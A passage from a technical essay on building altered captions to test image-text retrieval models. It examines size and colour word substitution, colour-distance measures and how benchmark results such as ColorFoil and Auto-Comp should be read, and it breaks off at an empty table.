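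"Minor" doesn't belong in these lists because it more often describes importance than physical size. A minor road may be a small one, but "a minor dog" is not a small dog. If the random choice gives each word the same chance, a quarter of all replacements for "large", "big", "enormous" and "huge" will be "minor". A tester using the lists could delete the word.

"Enormous" is the only one of the eight words that begins with a vowel, so substitution can leave the wrong article. "A small dog" becomes "a enormous dog" in a quarter of cases, and "an enormous dog" always becomes "an small dog" or something similar. The random choice also varies the strength of the edit. "Large" may become "small" in one caption and "tiny" in another, which makes it hard to compare results between captions. Fixed pairs would be better: "large" with "small", "big" with "little", and "huge" or "enormous" with "tiny".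 A few names, such as "Big Ben", also need to be excluded from the substitution.

The automatic lookup seems to have missed many adjectives. Out of some 34,000 queries, the size lists changed 10,471 and the WordNet antonyms changed 10,523, or about 31% in both cases. Since "large", "big", "small" and "little" all have direct antonyms, the lookup should have changed nearly all the queries that the lists changed, plus many more containing "young", "old", "long" or "wet". Yet it changed only 52 more queries than the lists did. Lymperaiou and colleagues don't name the program that labelled the adjectives or describe the lookup in full, so the cause could lie in either step.

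### A small elephant is a large animal

Even with a perfect list, the meaning of "large" is not obvious. One Dictionary.com definition is "exceeding that which is common to a kind or class", so whether something is large depends on the class it is compared with. A small elephant is a large animal, and it is far bigger than a large dog.

The American linguist Edward Sapir seems to have been the first to state explicitly, in 1944, that many adjectives change their meaning with the noun. "Tall" covers one range of heights for a person, another for a tree and a third for a building. So "tall building" can't mean "something that is both a building and in the set of tall things", because nearly every building is taller than a tall person and would qualify.

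The thresholds L(N) and S(N) depend on N. Suppose that dogs count as large above 60 centimetres at the shoulder and small below 40, and that elephants count as large above 3 metres and small below 2.2. A 2-metre elephant is then small, although it is more than three times as tall as a dog that barely counts as large.

A size edit keeps the noun and therefore the comparison class, so "a large elephant" and "a small elephant" both compare the animal with other elephants. This is useful to the tester because the altered query contradicts the original under any fixed standard of size. But the task is demanding for a model because it requires both information about how big elephants usually are and an estimate of this one's size from the photograph. If the elephant stands alone on a plain with nothing to show scale, even a person may be unable to tell whether it is large or small.

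### Three kinds of size in a photograph

A caption that calls an object large may refer to its real size, to how much of the picture it fills, or to how it compares with the things around it. These can differ completely:

| Photograph | Real size, for a bus | Size in the picture | Size beside its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A double-decker close to the camera, among cars | large | large | large |
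| A double-decker far away, among skyscrapers | large | small | small |
| A minibus close to the camera, among bicycles | small | large | large |
| A minibus far away, among coaches | small | small | small |

Size in the picture is the easiest kind to measure. Image collections often mark each object with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a box of 480 by 320 pixels around a nearby minibus covers half the area, while a box of 64 by 48 pixels around a distant double-decker covers 1%.

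Lymperaiou and colleagues use boxes in this way when they compare the target image with the image the system wrongly ranked first. They match objects of the same kind and compare the areas of their boxes, so a dog in the foreground counts as different from a dog in the background. For their best model, about a fifth of the matched objects differed noticeably in area. When people judged such pairs against the query, they marked size as wrong in only about 6%. The two figures measure different things, because the people counted only sizes that the query mentioned. A box can't show whether a dog is large for a dog, so box areas are not a valid test of whether "a large dog" is true.

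A model could take the same shortcut. If it has learned to connect "large" with objects that fill the frame, it will respond to a change from "large" to "small" without using the object's real size. Photographs in the first and last rows of the table can't reveal this, because all three kinds of size agree. They are good for a basic test, since the altered caption is false for every kind of size. To find out which kind the model uses, a tester needs photographs like the two in the middle. If "a large bus" ranks the nearby minibus above the distant double-decker, the model is probably relying on size in the picture. The nearby bus may also just be easier to recognise, so the tester should run "a bus" on the same two photographs and check whether the order changes.

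### From "little girl" to "big girl"

In one of Lymperaiou and Stamou's examples, the size edit changes "little" to "big" in the caption "a little girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin". The substitution fully meets the rules, since "little" and "big" are direct antonyms in WordNet and the new sentence is grammatical.

"Little girl" mainly conveys age, and most people would use it for a young child even if she is tall for her age. "Big girl" is not its opposite, because it can mean an older child, a heavily built one, or a young one being praised for tying her own shoes. In the last sense, both phrases may describe the same girl in the same photograph.

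The edit therefore removes information about age and may add information about build, so a drop in the ranking may have nothing to do with size. The other words on the list have the same problem, since "a large girl", "a huge girl" and "an enormous girl" all describe her build.

This is common in captions of people. "A small child" and "a little boy" also give an age, and "big brother" describes a place in the family. Flickr30k, which Lymperaiou and Stamou use, is mostly photographs of people, so the problem probably affects a considerable share of their size edits. The easiest remedy is to leave out size words that describe people, or to report them separately. To test age, "a teenage girl" is a much better replacement for "a little girl", because it keeps the noun, changes only the age, and is clearly false of a photograph of a four-year-old.

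### Choosing the opposites by hand

For Probe-C, the part of their benchmark that deals with attributes, Schiappa and colleagues used a program to find adjective-noun pairs in COCO captions and matched the visual adjectives with their antonyms by hand rather than by automatic lookup. They then looked for two images of the same kind of object with opposite attributes. Each test item has two such images and a text for each, such as "a small dog" and "a large dog".

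Because of the second image, the altered text is nearly always plausible. "A large dog" can appear as the opposite of "a small dog" only because somebody described a dog in another photograph as large, and the test includes that photograph. Pairs like "an old car" and "a young car" will hardly ever arise, even though Schiappa and colleagues put "young", "old" and "new" in a single category for age.

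Matching by hand is also less work than the number of items suggests, because the 79,925 items that swap an attribute use only 114 attributes, an average of about 700 items each. About a fifth of the items, 16,575, concern size. The size category has 14 words, including "tall", "short", "long" and "thin", which are missing from the lists of Lymperaiou and colleagues. It also includes "chubby" and "pudgy", so it mixes the size of objects with the build of people and animals.

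Matching antonyms by hand doesn't guarantee that the altered text is false of the image. Schiappa and colleagues give such a guarantee as the reason for using antonyms, but they matched words, and the words came from annotators with different standards. One annotator may call a medium-sized dog "small" and another may call it "large", and a photograph of a small dog may have a large one in the background. Exclusive opposites largely avoid the problem of differing standards, but a second object in the image can still make the altered text true.

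Automatic lookup can handle adjectives that nobody thought to put on a list, and other researchers can repeat it exactly if the tester records the WordNet version and the random choices. The wider coverage matters less for captions of ordinary photographs, because a short list of common adjectives covers much of the material. Most of the bad test captions come from mistakes in those few words.

The two methods also combine well. WordNet can propose the opposites, and a person can then approve them for each combination of an adjective and a type of noun:

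| Adjective | Type of noun | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| old | person | young |
| old | vehicle, building | new |
| short | person | tall |
| short | hair, sleeves | long |
| light | colour word | dark |
| large | vehicle, animal | small |
| little | child | none, skip the caption |
| heavy | box, suitcase | none, skip the caption |

A table like this excludes antonyms for the wrong sense of an adjective and most antonyms that can't be seen in a picture. Someone still has to check each picture for a second object, such as another dog in the background, that the altered caption might correctly describe.

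## Changing colour words

Colours need their own method because most of them have no opposite. A tester could change a red bus to blue, green or yellow, but needs a rule to exclude colours too close to the original, such as "crimson".

Colour is worth testing because captions often mention it and retrieval systems often get it wrong. In the 2022 experiment, Lymperaiou and colleagues changed a colour in 16,007 queries, about 47% of the total, compared with about 31% for size. They also asked people to compare unaltered queries with the wrong images that their best text model had ranked first. The evaluators marked the object's colour as wrong in about 17% of these cases, nearly three times as often as its size. For the query "A herd of zebras grazing in a lush green field", the model ranked an image of zebras on dry, yellow ground first and the target image 294th.

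### Choosing a colour by its distance

Lymperaiou and colleagues use the colours of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Each name comes with three RGB values, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen, usually from 0 to 255. The program works as follows:

1. Find a colour name in the query.
2. Look up its RGB values and measure the distance to the other named colours.
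3. Discard every colour that is closer than a set threshold.
4. Put one of the remaining colours in place of the original.

The procedure has two versions. "Color-all" draws the replacement from all the named colours, and "color-in" draws it only from colours that the dataset mentions. In the examples from Lymperaiou and Stamou's 2025 experiment, color-all produced the "wheat dog" mentioned earlier, while color-in turned the same black dog into "a wet tan dog", which somebody might write. But color-in also produced "a wet chocolate dog" when the program changed only one colour in the caption. A word can get onto the color-in list because it suits one object in the dataset, and the program may then apply it to any other.

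The simplest measure of distance treats the three RGB values as coordinates:

d = √[(R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²]

W3C, the web's main standards body, lists red as (255, 0, 0) and brown as (165, 42, 42) in *CSS/Properties/color/keywords*. The values differ by 90, 42 and 42. The squares of these differences add up to 11,628, and the square root of that sum gives a distance of about 108. The distance from green (0, 128, 0) to lime (0, 255, 0) is 127, and from black (0, 0, 0) to navy (0, 0, 128) it is 128.

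The threshold is meant to guarantee a visible change, but Lymperaiou and colleagues don't give its value. If it is 120, the program rejects "brown" as a replacement for "red", although a brown car is clearly not red. It accepts "lime" for "green", although most people would call a lime-coloured shirt green. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any value low enough to allow red to become brown also allows green to become lime.

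Taking the most distant colour, which is the stated aim of the 2025 version, avoids most near misses but favours odd words. The printed examples also don't follow that rule strictly. Black is about 376 from wheat but 442 from white, so "a wet white dog" would have been both a larger change and a better caption. This is probably because the program pairs all the original and replacement words at once to make the total similarity as low as possible, and can use each replacement for only one original. If "white" is paired with another colour, black must be paired with something else.

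### Colour difference and colour names

RGB values specify colours for a screen, and equal steps in them don't look equally large to people. The usual alternative is CIELAB, a 1976 colour system designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. Its three coordinates are lightness, a green-to-red scale and a blue-to-yellow scale. The distance formula is the same, with these coordinates in place of the RGB values.

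| Change | RGB distance | CIELAB distance | Change of everyday colour name |
|---|---|---|---|
| pink to white | 82 | 29 | yes |
| red to brown | 108 | 50 | yes |
| green to lime | 127 | 63 | no, both are green |
| black to navy | 128 | 81 | yes, from black to blue |
| red to blue | 361 | 176 | yes |

CIELAB is a better measure of how different two colours look, but it ranks these five changes in the same order. Green to lime is still a larger change than red to brown or pink to white. Colour words cover ranges of very different sizes. "Green" applies to colours from nearly black to nearly yellow, so two greens can be further apart than a red and a brown. Distance alone can't show whether the new word would be false of the object, because that depends on where people draw the boundaries between colour words.

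Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's classic work on basic colour terms identified eleven categories: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. A tester can assign every colour name to one of these categories, with lime counted as green, crimson as red and navy as blue, and accept only replacements from a different category. The tester would then correctly accept changing "red" to "brown" and reject changing "green" to "lime".

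Requiring the replacement to come from a different colour category doesn't deal with black and navy, because people may well disagree about which word fits a man's dark suit in a photograph. Colour distance is still useful as a second check, but it should be calculated from the colours in the photograph rather than from the words' standard values, because a navy suit in a dim room may look almost black on the screen.

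The standard values also depend on the list. According to Matplotlib's *List of named colors*, the library offers the CSS colour names used in web pages and almost 1,000 names from a survey by the webcomic xkcd. Of the 148 CSS names, 95 also occur in the survey, but only "black", "white" and "cyan" have the same values in both. "Blue" is (0, 0, 255) in one and (3, 67, 223) in the other. The two are about 74 apart, slightly further than red is from crimson on the CSS list. The single-word names "sandybrown" and "hotpink" suggest that the Athens group used the CSS colours.

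### How consistently models name colours

A test that relies on basic colour terms assumes that the model uses them roughly as people do. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for models that answer questions about images. It repeated Berlin and Kay's experiment, which uses 330 standard colour samples, with six models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models agreed with human colour names in 83% to 100% of cases on 111 highly saturated, typical samples, and in 64% to 83% of cases on all 330.

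Part of that fall may be due to a difference in the reference answers, which came from people for the smaller set and from two computational models of human colour naming for the full set. A fall still makes sense, because people also agree most on typical colours and find a greyish blue-green hard to name.

In a larger experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the models 957 plain squares of colour and asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times for each square. The models had 21 terms in common, which made up about two thirds of the answers. GLM-4.1V used these terms in more than 88% of its answers and called many different shades simply "blue". Qwen2.5 used other terms about half the time, often adding a modifier, as in "light blue".

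A larger vocabulary didn't mean more consistent naming. For each of 24 colour names, GLM-4.1V gave at least one sample that name all hundred times. Qwen2.5 did this for two names. Changing "light blue" to "blue" would therefore be a poor test of Qwen2.5, because the model may switch between those names for the same square.

The experiment also separated hue (whether a colour is red, green, blue and so on) from brightness and saturation (how strong or greyish the colour is). Hue supplied 58% to 74% of the information about which name a model would choose for the 21 common terms, but only 51% to 53% for names with modifiers, where brightness and saturation mattered more than they did for the common terms. So changing "red" to "blue" mainly tests hue, while changing "dark blue" to "light blue" mainly tests brightness. A model could easily be good at one and bad at the other, so a tester should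 report the two results separately.

"Green" covered the widest range of hues in every model, and "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ones. This is another reason to avoid replacing one shade of green with another. The results may not apply to retrieval models such as CLIP, which rank images instead of naming colours, or to photographs, which have shadows and reflections that a plain square lacks. They still support using typical colours with common names, because a failure on those is much harder to excuse.

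### Colour words with other meanings

Finding the colour names in a caption looks like the easy part of the procedure, but many of them have other uses. The W3C list includes "chocolate", "wheat", "salmon", "tomato", "snow" and "orange", all of which are also things that people photograph. A program that only looks for words on the list will make mistakes like these:

| Original phrase | Careless edit | Problem |
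|---|---|---|
| an orange on a plate | an blue on a plate | "orange" is the fruit |
| a slice of chocolate cake | a slice of pink cake | "chocolate" is the flavour, and the icing may be pink |
| a man skiing on snow | a man skiing on brown | "snow" is not a colour here |
| a glass of white wine | a glass of yellow wine | white wine is pale yellow, so the edit is true |
| a red traffic light | a white traffic light | the new phrase may describe the casing instead of the lamp |
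| a dark blue jacket | a dark white jacket | the modifier doesn't fit the new colour |

Part-of-speech tagging catches "orange" and "snow", since both are nouns in these captions. It may not catch "chocolate cake", because "chocolate" comes before the noun, as an adjective would. The remedy is either a list of words that need a person's approval or a much shorter list of colours. Restricting the search to the eleven basic colour terms removes every food on the list except "orange".

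The "white" in "white wine" is part of the drink's name, and people use it even though the wine isn't white. Changing it to "red" gives a natural caption that is false of the picture, so the edit is usable. But the edit also replaces one kind of wine with another, and a model may match "red wine" to the right pictures without using "red" as a colour. The tester should count such cases separately or leave them out.

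The same ambiguity affects the replacement word. "A wet wheat dog" is hard to read as a description of colour, since "wheat" normally refers to the cereal. If the target drops in the ranking, it may be because the query now suggests a field. The problem with "sandybrown" is that it is a label from a computer program and rare in ordinary text. A program could add the missing space to produce a natural caption, "a sandy brown dog".

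These errors also inflate the counts. COCO has many pictures of food and skiing, so more captions contain a listed colour name than describe a colour. Some of the 16,007 altered queries in the 2022 experiment may refer to oranges or chocolate cakes rather than colours, but the total alone doesn't show how many.

### Choosing between the true colour and a false one

*ColorFoil* (Samin, Ahmed and Rafee, 2024) was the first benchmark devoted to colour edits. It uses the edited text as a rival caption instead of a query. A model receives an image with its true caption and an altered one, and passes if it scores the true caption higher. The benchmark has 2,507 image-caption pairs from COCO and 2,500 from Flickr30k.

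Samin and colleagues started with 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO and searched the captions for 147 colour names from a Python package. About half the captions contained at least one. They replaced every colour name in these captions with a random choice from ten common ones: blue, black, red, pink, yellow, grey, orange, white, green and brown. For example, "A blue bus driving down a street past a park" became "A brown bus driving down a street past a park".

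The short list of replacements was a good decision because it rules out phrases such as "a wheat dog" and "a hot-pink toy". But the program doesn't check how much the new colour differs from the original, and it excludes the original word only if that word is one of the ten. "A crimson shirt" can become "a red shirt", which is still true, and "a gray cat" can become "a grey cat" unless the program treats the two spellings as one word.

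Samin and colleagues ran the test with one, two and four altered captions per image. A model that guesses would be right 50%, 33% and 20% of the time. These are the results for the COCO images:

| Model | One altered caption | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupViT | 82.7% | 73.1% | 63.8% |
| CLIPSeg | 83.1% | 74.0% | 64.6% |
| CLIP | 84.4% | 76.2% | 67.4% |
| AltCLIP | 84.9% | 77.3% | 69.1% |
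| ALIGN | 86.0% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| ViLT | 95.7% | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| BridgeTower | 97.3% | 95.7% | 92.6% |

The Flickr30k results are within five percentage points of these. In both collections, ViLT and BridgeTower, at the bottom of the table, do far better than the other models. They process text and image together, while CLIP embeds them separately. They were also trained on only about 4 million images, compared with CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, so a lack of data doesn't explain CLIP's weakness on this test.

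Joint processing may well explain the advantage of ViLT and BridgeTower, but their training also differed in that they had to decide whether a given text and image belong together, which is almost exactly what the benchmark tests. The comparison can't separate the benefit of joint processing from that of this training.

CLIP chose the true caption over a single altered one 84.4% of the time, and over four altered ones 67.4% of the time. If its errors on the four captions were independent, it would have beaten all four only about 51% of the time (0.844⁴). Its mistakes must therefore cluster on certain images, where several wrong colours beat the right one.

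Some of these images are probably difficult for reasons such as a small object or poor light, and others may have faulty captions. In one error that Samin and colleagues print, CLIP ranks "a white traffic light" above "a red traffic light" for a picture taken at night. The centre of a bright lamp often looks white in a photograph, and the casing could be any colour, so the example is weak evidence that CLIP confuses red with white. In another, CLIP ranks "light brown water" above "light blue water" for a surfer on a wave. Waves stir up sand, which can turn water brown, so it is hard to say how bad that mistake is without the photograph. In a third, CLIP ranks a red jersey above a black one for a baseball pitcher, which looks like a plain error.

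Other flaws make the test easier than it should be. The printed examples include a park filled with "red grass" and some "very big furry green bears", both of which a model could reject from the text alone. In another example, "An orange and black train" becomes "An blue and purple train", because the program changes only the colour words, and a model could identify the altered caption by its wrong article. Changing every colour also makes the test easier, since a caption with three wrong colours gives a model three chances to spot a mismatch. CLIP's 84.4% therefore probably overstates how well it handles a single, plausible colour change in a photograph.

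### Colours on more than one object

In most photographs, a model has to match each colour to the right object. If the caption is "a red car beside a blue bench", a tester can change "red" to "yellow" or to "blue". Both edits make the caption false, but the picture contains blue and no yellow. A model that only detects which colours are in the image will reject the yellow car and may accept the blue one.

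Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, built a benchmark that can separate these abilities. They used an image generator to make pictures of one, two or three everyday objects in specified colours, drawing on 250 objects and 20 colours. Automatic checks, which agreed with human judges in at least 94% of cases, then removed pictures with the wrong objects or colours. Each combination had one version on a white background and another in a realistic scene with a more natural caption. Generated pictures are less varied than photographs, but the tester knows which colours they are supposed to contain.

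The pictures with one object are a clean test of colour substitution. The model had to choose the right colour word from all 20. On white backgrounds, a large CLIP model (ViT-H/14) chose correctly 90.2% of the time, and the largest version of SigLIP 2, a newer dual encoder, 91.7%. In realistic scenes, the figures were 81.7% and 85.0%. These models can match a colour word to an isolated object, even when the wrong answers include similar shades.

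With several objects, Sbrolli and colleagues used two kinds of altered captions. In one, the colours change places between the objects. The other includes every way of filling the caption with the original objects and colours, repeats allowed, so that "a red cube and a blue sphere" competes with "a red cube and a red sphere" and "a blue cube and a red cube". The table gives the results for white backgrounds, with those of InternVL3-14B, a model that answers questions in words, and of human judges:

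| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-H/14 | SigLIP 2 Giant | InternVL3-14B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, colours exchanged | 50% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| Two objects, all combinations | 6.3% | 49.1% | 54.3% | 74.8% | 97.5% |
| Three objects, colours exchanged | 16.7% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| Three objects, all combinations | 0.1% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 39.8% | 96.0% |

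The dual encoders' accuracy falls from about 90% with one object to roughly chance when three objects exchange colours. None of the 20 dual encoders scored above about 20% on that test. They evidently detect the colours but not which object each belongs to. InternVL3 does far better on exchanged colours, but it also loses a lot of accuracy when the altered captions contain repeats. The people in the last row had an easier task because they chose from 50 captions instead of 729.

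The tests with all combinations may be slightly unfair to the models. For two objects there are four ways to fill the object slots and four ways to fill the colour slots, which gives 16 captions, or 15 without the original. One of the 15 is "a blue sphere and a red cube", which only reverses the order of the original and is still true. People could hardly have scored 97.5% by choosing between two true captions, so they may have seen a corrected list or received credit for either answer. If neither correction was made for the models, their scores in those two rows are too low. The tests with exchanged colours don't have this problem.

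Colours were harder in realistic scenes than on white backgrounds. Sbrolli and colleagues compared pictures of the same objects in the same colours, and SigLIP 2 Giant's score on all combinations of two objects fell from 52.3% on white backgrounds to 41.8% in realistic scenes. The scenes contain other coloured things, such as furniture and walls, and the model may attach their colours to the objects in the caption. Nearly every photograph in COCO has a background of this kind, so scores from white backgrounds are a best case.

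Training on altered captions helped most when two colours were exchanged. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained this way, scored 64.2% on that test, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. With all combinations, the score rose only from 34.3% to 37.5%. The training seems to have taught the model that particular kind of edit more than the general skill.

The difficulty of a colour-substitution test depends on the new colour. If a test changes the colour of a car in the caption to one that is absent from the picture, current dual encoders mostly pass. The test is harder when the new colour is already on another object. Changing a single word is enough to create this harder test, as long as the picture doesn't also contain a second car in that colour.

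### Objects in unusual colours

A model may recognise some objects by their typical colour. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on pictures of fruit and vegetables in the wrong colours. They combined 37 kinds of produce with nine colours to make 333 phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". They collected 20 images from the web for each phrase and removed irrelevant ones by hand.

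CLIP correctly named 81.0% of ordinary pictures of the same 37 kinds, but only 51.3% of the pictures in varied colours. Its errors often followed the colour. For example, it tended to mistake a yellow eggplant for a lemon. Adding descriptive words that Gare and colleagues had selected by comparing them with images to the names raised accuracy on the varied-colour pictures to 55.1%, but most of the gap remained.

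Gare and colleagues attribute the entire 30-point fall to colour, which is too strong. Their new images include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured pictures, and a blue lemon made with photo-editing software may be strange in ways other than its colour. The result also comes from a single, fairly small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network. However, a change of drawing style wouldn't explain the specific drift from eggplant to lemon.

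Changing a colour word may affect which objects a query matches, not just their colour. When "a purple eggplant" becomes "a yellow eggplant", the query may move towards lemons and bananas as well as away from purple things. The target would drop in the ranking, and the tester would conclude that the model had noticed the wrong colour on the eggplant. If the new list began with lemons, that conclusion would be only partly right. The tester can check this by looking at the images that replace the target.

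Colour words can also carry information about an object's condition. Gare and colleagues note that objects that score high on "ripe" in CLIP also score high on "red". Changing "a red tomato" to "a green tomato" may therefore change both the colour and the ripeness the query suggests. The edit is still fair, since a green tomato is usually unripe, but it doesn't isolate colour the way changing a red car to a green one does.

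Cars, shirts, umbrellas and buses are best for testing colour alone, because they come in many colours and none of those colours suggests a different kind of object. Fruit, vegetables and animals are better tested as a separate group. Comparing the two groups would show how much a model's response to a colour word depends on the colours it has learned to associate with the object.

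## What altered queries do to the ranking

Lymperaiou and colleagues applied antonym, colour and size edits to one large set of captions. About 70% of the targets changed rank after an edit, and more fell than rose. Recall barely changed, partly because each average also includes all the captions that had no suitable word to replace. The researchers concluded that the search system's response to the altered queries was "virtually the same" as before, but their figures don't support that as a general statement.

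### A search through descriptions, not pictures

The experiment covers about 34,000 images that are in both COCO and Visual Genome. The model that produced the rankings compared captions with written descriptions of the images and had no access to the images themselves, although the paper calls the task text-image retrieval. Lymperaiou and colleagues used the images only afterwards, to compare wrong results with the targets. The results therefore apply to a sentence model and can't show how CLIP, or any other model that processes images, handles adjectives.

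Lymperaiou and colleagues represented each image by the average embedding of its short region descriptions from Visual Genome. They used the COCO captions as queries and ranked the images by cosine similarity.

Matching every caption against every average takes more than a billion comparisons. Of the 23 sentence models tried, the best was a small one called paraphrase-MiniLM-L3, which was used for the altered queries. Models of this family probably did best because they were trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, including COCO and Flickr captions. With the original captions, paraphrase-MiniLM-L3 ranked the target first for 15.31% of queries and in the top ten for 39.48%, and the target's median rank was 23.

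The averaging reduces the effect of a single adjective. If two of an image's 42 or so descriptions mention that the bus is red, they make up less than 5% of the average, and the rest describe the road, the sky and the people at the stop. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the query may then change the score very little, even if the sentence model distinguishes the two colours well. If no description mentions the bus's colour, "blue" contradicts none of them. Using a machine-written summary of the descriptions instead of the average lowered Recall@1 to about 10% or 12%, depending on the summariser.

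### How many targets moved

This table shows how the target's rank changed when the program altered a query. The two colour rows differ in where the new colour came from, either the full list of colour names or only those in the dataset.

| Edit | Queries altered | Share of all queries | Target fell | Target rose | Target stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 10,523 | 30.93% | 41.3% | 27.7% | 31.0% |
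| Colour, full list | 16,007 | 47.04% | 48.3% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Colour, dataset only | 16,007 | 47.04% | 49.7% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Size | 10,471 | 30.77% | 37.3% | 28.3% | 34.5% |

In all four rows, more targets fell than rose, by 27 percentage points for colours from the dataset, 24 for colours from the full list, 14 for antonyms and 9 for sizes. An edit that changed the ranks at random, without making the targets match any worse, would move about as many up as down.

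Even the gap for sizes is too large to be an accident. Of the 6,863 targets that size edits moved, 3,902 went down and 2,961 went up, a difference of 941. If each target had been equally likely to go up or down, a difference of more than about 160 would occur only one time in twenty. So the sentence model responded to size words, on average in the expected direction.

These counts don't show how far each target fell, because a slip from 500th to 501st place counts as much as a drop from first to 100th. Many scores in a gallery of 34,000 are almost equal, so a tiny change in the query is enough to alter most ranks. There was also no control edit, so some of the falls may be a response to any new word rather than to its meaning. Tran and Rossetto saw rankings shift after rewording that kept the meaning.

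### Why recall hardly changed

Recall looks much more stable than the individual ranks:

| Queries | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Drop in Recall@1 per altered query | Drop in Recall@10 per altered query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.31% | 39.48% | | |
| Antonym | 15.13% | 38.82% | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Colour, full list | 14.52% | 38.16% | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Colour, dataset only | 14.52% | 38.05% | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
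| Size | 15.19% | 39.32% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

The two recall columns give the published figures, and the last two columns correct them for dilution. The published figures almost certainly include the captions that the program left unchanged, because Lymperaiou and colleagues define Recall@k as a proportion of all the queries and compare every edit with the same original score for the complete set. They state that their counts of rising and falling targets cover only the altered queries, but they do not state this restriction for the recall figures.

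A caption that hasn't changed gives the same ranking as before, so it adds nothing to the drop. If p is the share of queries that the program altered, then

drop over all queries = p × drop among altered queries

Colour substitution altered a fraction p = 0.4704 of the queries and lowered Recall@1 over all queries by 0.79 points, from 15.31 to 14.52. The drop among the altered queries was therefore 0.79/0.4704, or about 1.7 points. The same calculation gives about 0.6 points for antonyms (0.18/0.3093) and about 0.4 points for sizes (0.12/0.3077).

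If the edited captions started at about the average of 15.3%, the colour edits removed about one in nine of the targets from first place, the antonym edits about one in 26 and the size edits about one in 39. These figures are rough because captions with a colour or size word may have been easier or harder than average before the edit. Lymperaiou and colleagues could have avoided this problem by reporting recall for the altered captions alone, before and after the edit.

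The corrected drops are also net figures. Across 10,471 altered queries, the size edits left about 41 fewer targets in first place. Perhaps 61 targets lost first place and 20 gained it, or 541 lost it and 500 gained it. In the second case, the top of the lists would change a great deal, but the average would barely reflect it.

Recall@1 is also insensitive here because about 85% of the targets weren't in first place originally, so they couldn't lose it. The targets that did start in first place probably belong to unusual scenes and score well above the next image, and changing a single adjective seldom closes that gap. Recall@10 is somewhat more sensitive. The antonym edits lowered it by 2.1 points per altered query and the colour edits by about 3, but the size edits still lowered it by only 0.5.

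"Virtually the same" is therefore a fair description of the published averages and a reasonable one of how size edits affect the top results, but it is misleading about colour. Lymperaiou and colleagues also examined the results of altered queries and found that the system tended to preserve the kind of object and disregard the altered attribute. They note that this could indicate robustness or a bias towards object identity. The corrected numbers fit their description if "disregard" means giving the attribute little weight rather than none.

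### When the target should stay first, or even rise

An altered query describes the target less accurately, but the target may still be the best match in the gallery, so it isn't necessarily a fault if recall drops only slightly.

Suppose the query is "a brown dog riding a surfboard" and the gallery has only one picture of a dog on a surfboard. The closest rival shows a white dog on a beach. The program changes "brown" to "white", with these invented scores:

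| Image | "a brown dog riding a surfboard" | "a white dog riding a surfboard" |
|---|---|---|
| Target: brown dog on a surfboard | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Rival: white dog on a beach | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Changing the colour in the query lowered the target's score and raised the rival's, so the model's scores do depend on colour. The target still ranks first, and most people who asked for a white dog on a surfboard would probably accept that order.

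In general, let m be the target's original lead over a rival. Let d_T be the amount by which the edit lowers the target's score, and d_R the amount by which it lowers the rival's. The target stays ahead as long as

m > d_T − d_R

In the example, the target's lead over the rival, m, is 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.14. The target loses 0.05 and the rival gains 0.03, so d_T − d_R is 0.05 − (−0.03) = 0.08, which is less than m, and the target stays ahead. A model that gives colour more weight would have a larger d_T − d_R, but the order changes only if that difference exceeds m, which depends on the other pictures in the gallery. The same model could therefore look insensitive to colour in a small gallery and sensitive in a large one.

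The target can also rise in the ranking when the edited query no longer describes it. For example, the query "a red umbrella on a crowded street" ranks a close-up of a red umbrella first, with a score of 0.36, and the target, a busy street with a small red umbrella in it, second, with 0.34. When "red" is changed to "blue", the close-up drops to 0.27 because it shows little apart from the umbrella. The target drops only to 0.31 because the street still matches. The target is now first, so the query changes from a failure to a success under Recall@1. The model has made no error, but the change raises the average, which Lymperaiou and colleagues expected to fall.

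Some targets should fall in the ranking, some should stay and a few should rise, so nobody knows what drop in recall a perfect system would show on these 34,000 images. Finding out would require checking, for each altered query, whether the gallery contains a better match than the original target. A drop of 1.7 points may be far too small, but the recall figures alone are not enough to establish that.

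Recall can also rise after edits that only add noise. Hendriksen and colleagues applied 13 edits to captions from COCO, Flickr30k and a more detailed version of each, and tested the edited captions on four dual encoders: CLIP, ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT. The edits shuffled words, introduced typing errors, substituted related words or added irrelevant statements, but none replaced an attribute with its opposite or with another colour or size. Most of the edits lowered recall, and shuffling all the words usually lowered it the most.

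Some edits improved the ranking. Misspelling "couple" as "coupel" in a caption about a rose beside a couple of mugs improved the result for that query, but misspelling "motorcycles" as "omtorcycles" in another caption made the result worse. Across all the Flickr30k captions, adding an irrelevant statement raised the sum of AltCLIP's Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 from 155.22 to 157.08, an average gain of about 0.6 points per measure.

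The largest increase was from 126.52 to 139.32, for CLIP on the detailed version of Flickr30k after related words were substituted. This increase is doubtful and may be a misprint, because the same edit lowered CLIP's score on the other three collections. The smaller increases are more believable, and they are a reason to read the 2022 results cautiously. If an irrelevant statement can change recall by 0.6 points, a change of 0.4 points after a size edit isn't strong evidence that a model has understood "small". The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different models and data.

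### Other images that fit the query

Both the original and the altered scores count only one image as correct for each query. In the 2022 experiment, the first-ranked image for 28,817 original captions was not the caption's own. Lymperaiou and colleagues showed people some of these failures and asked them what was wrong with the first-ranked image, considering only what the query mentioned.

| Judgement | Share of cases |
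|---|---|
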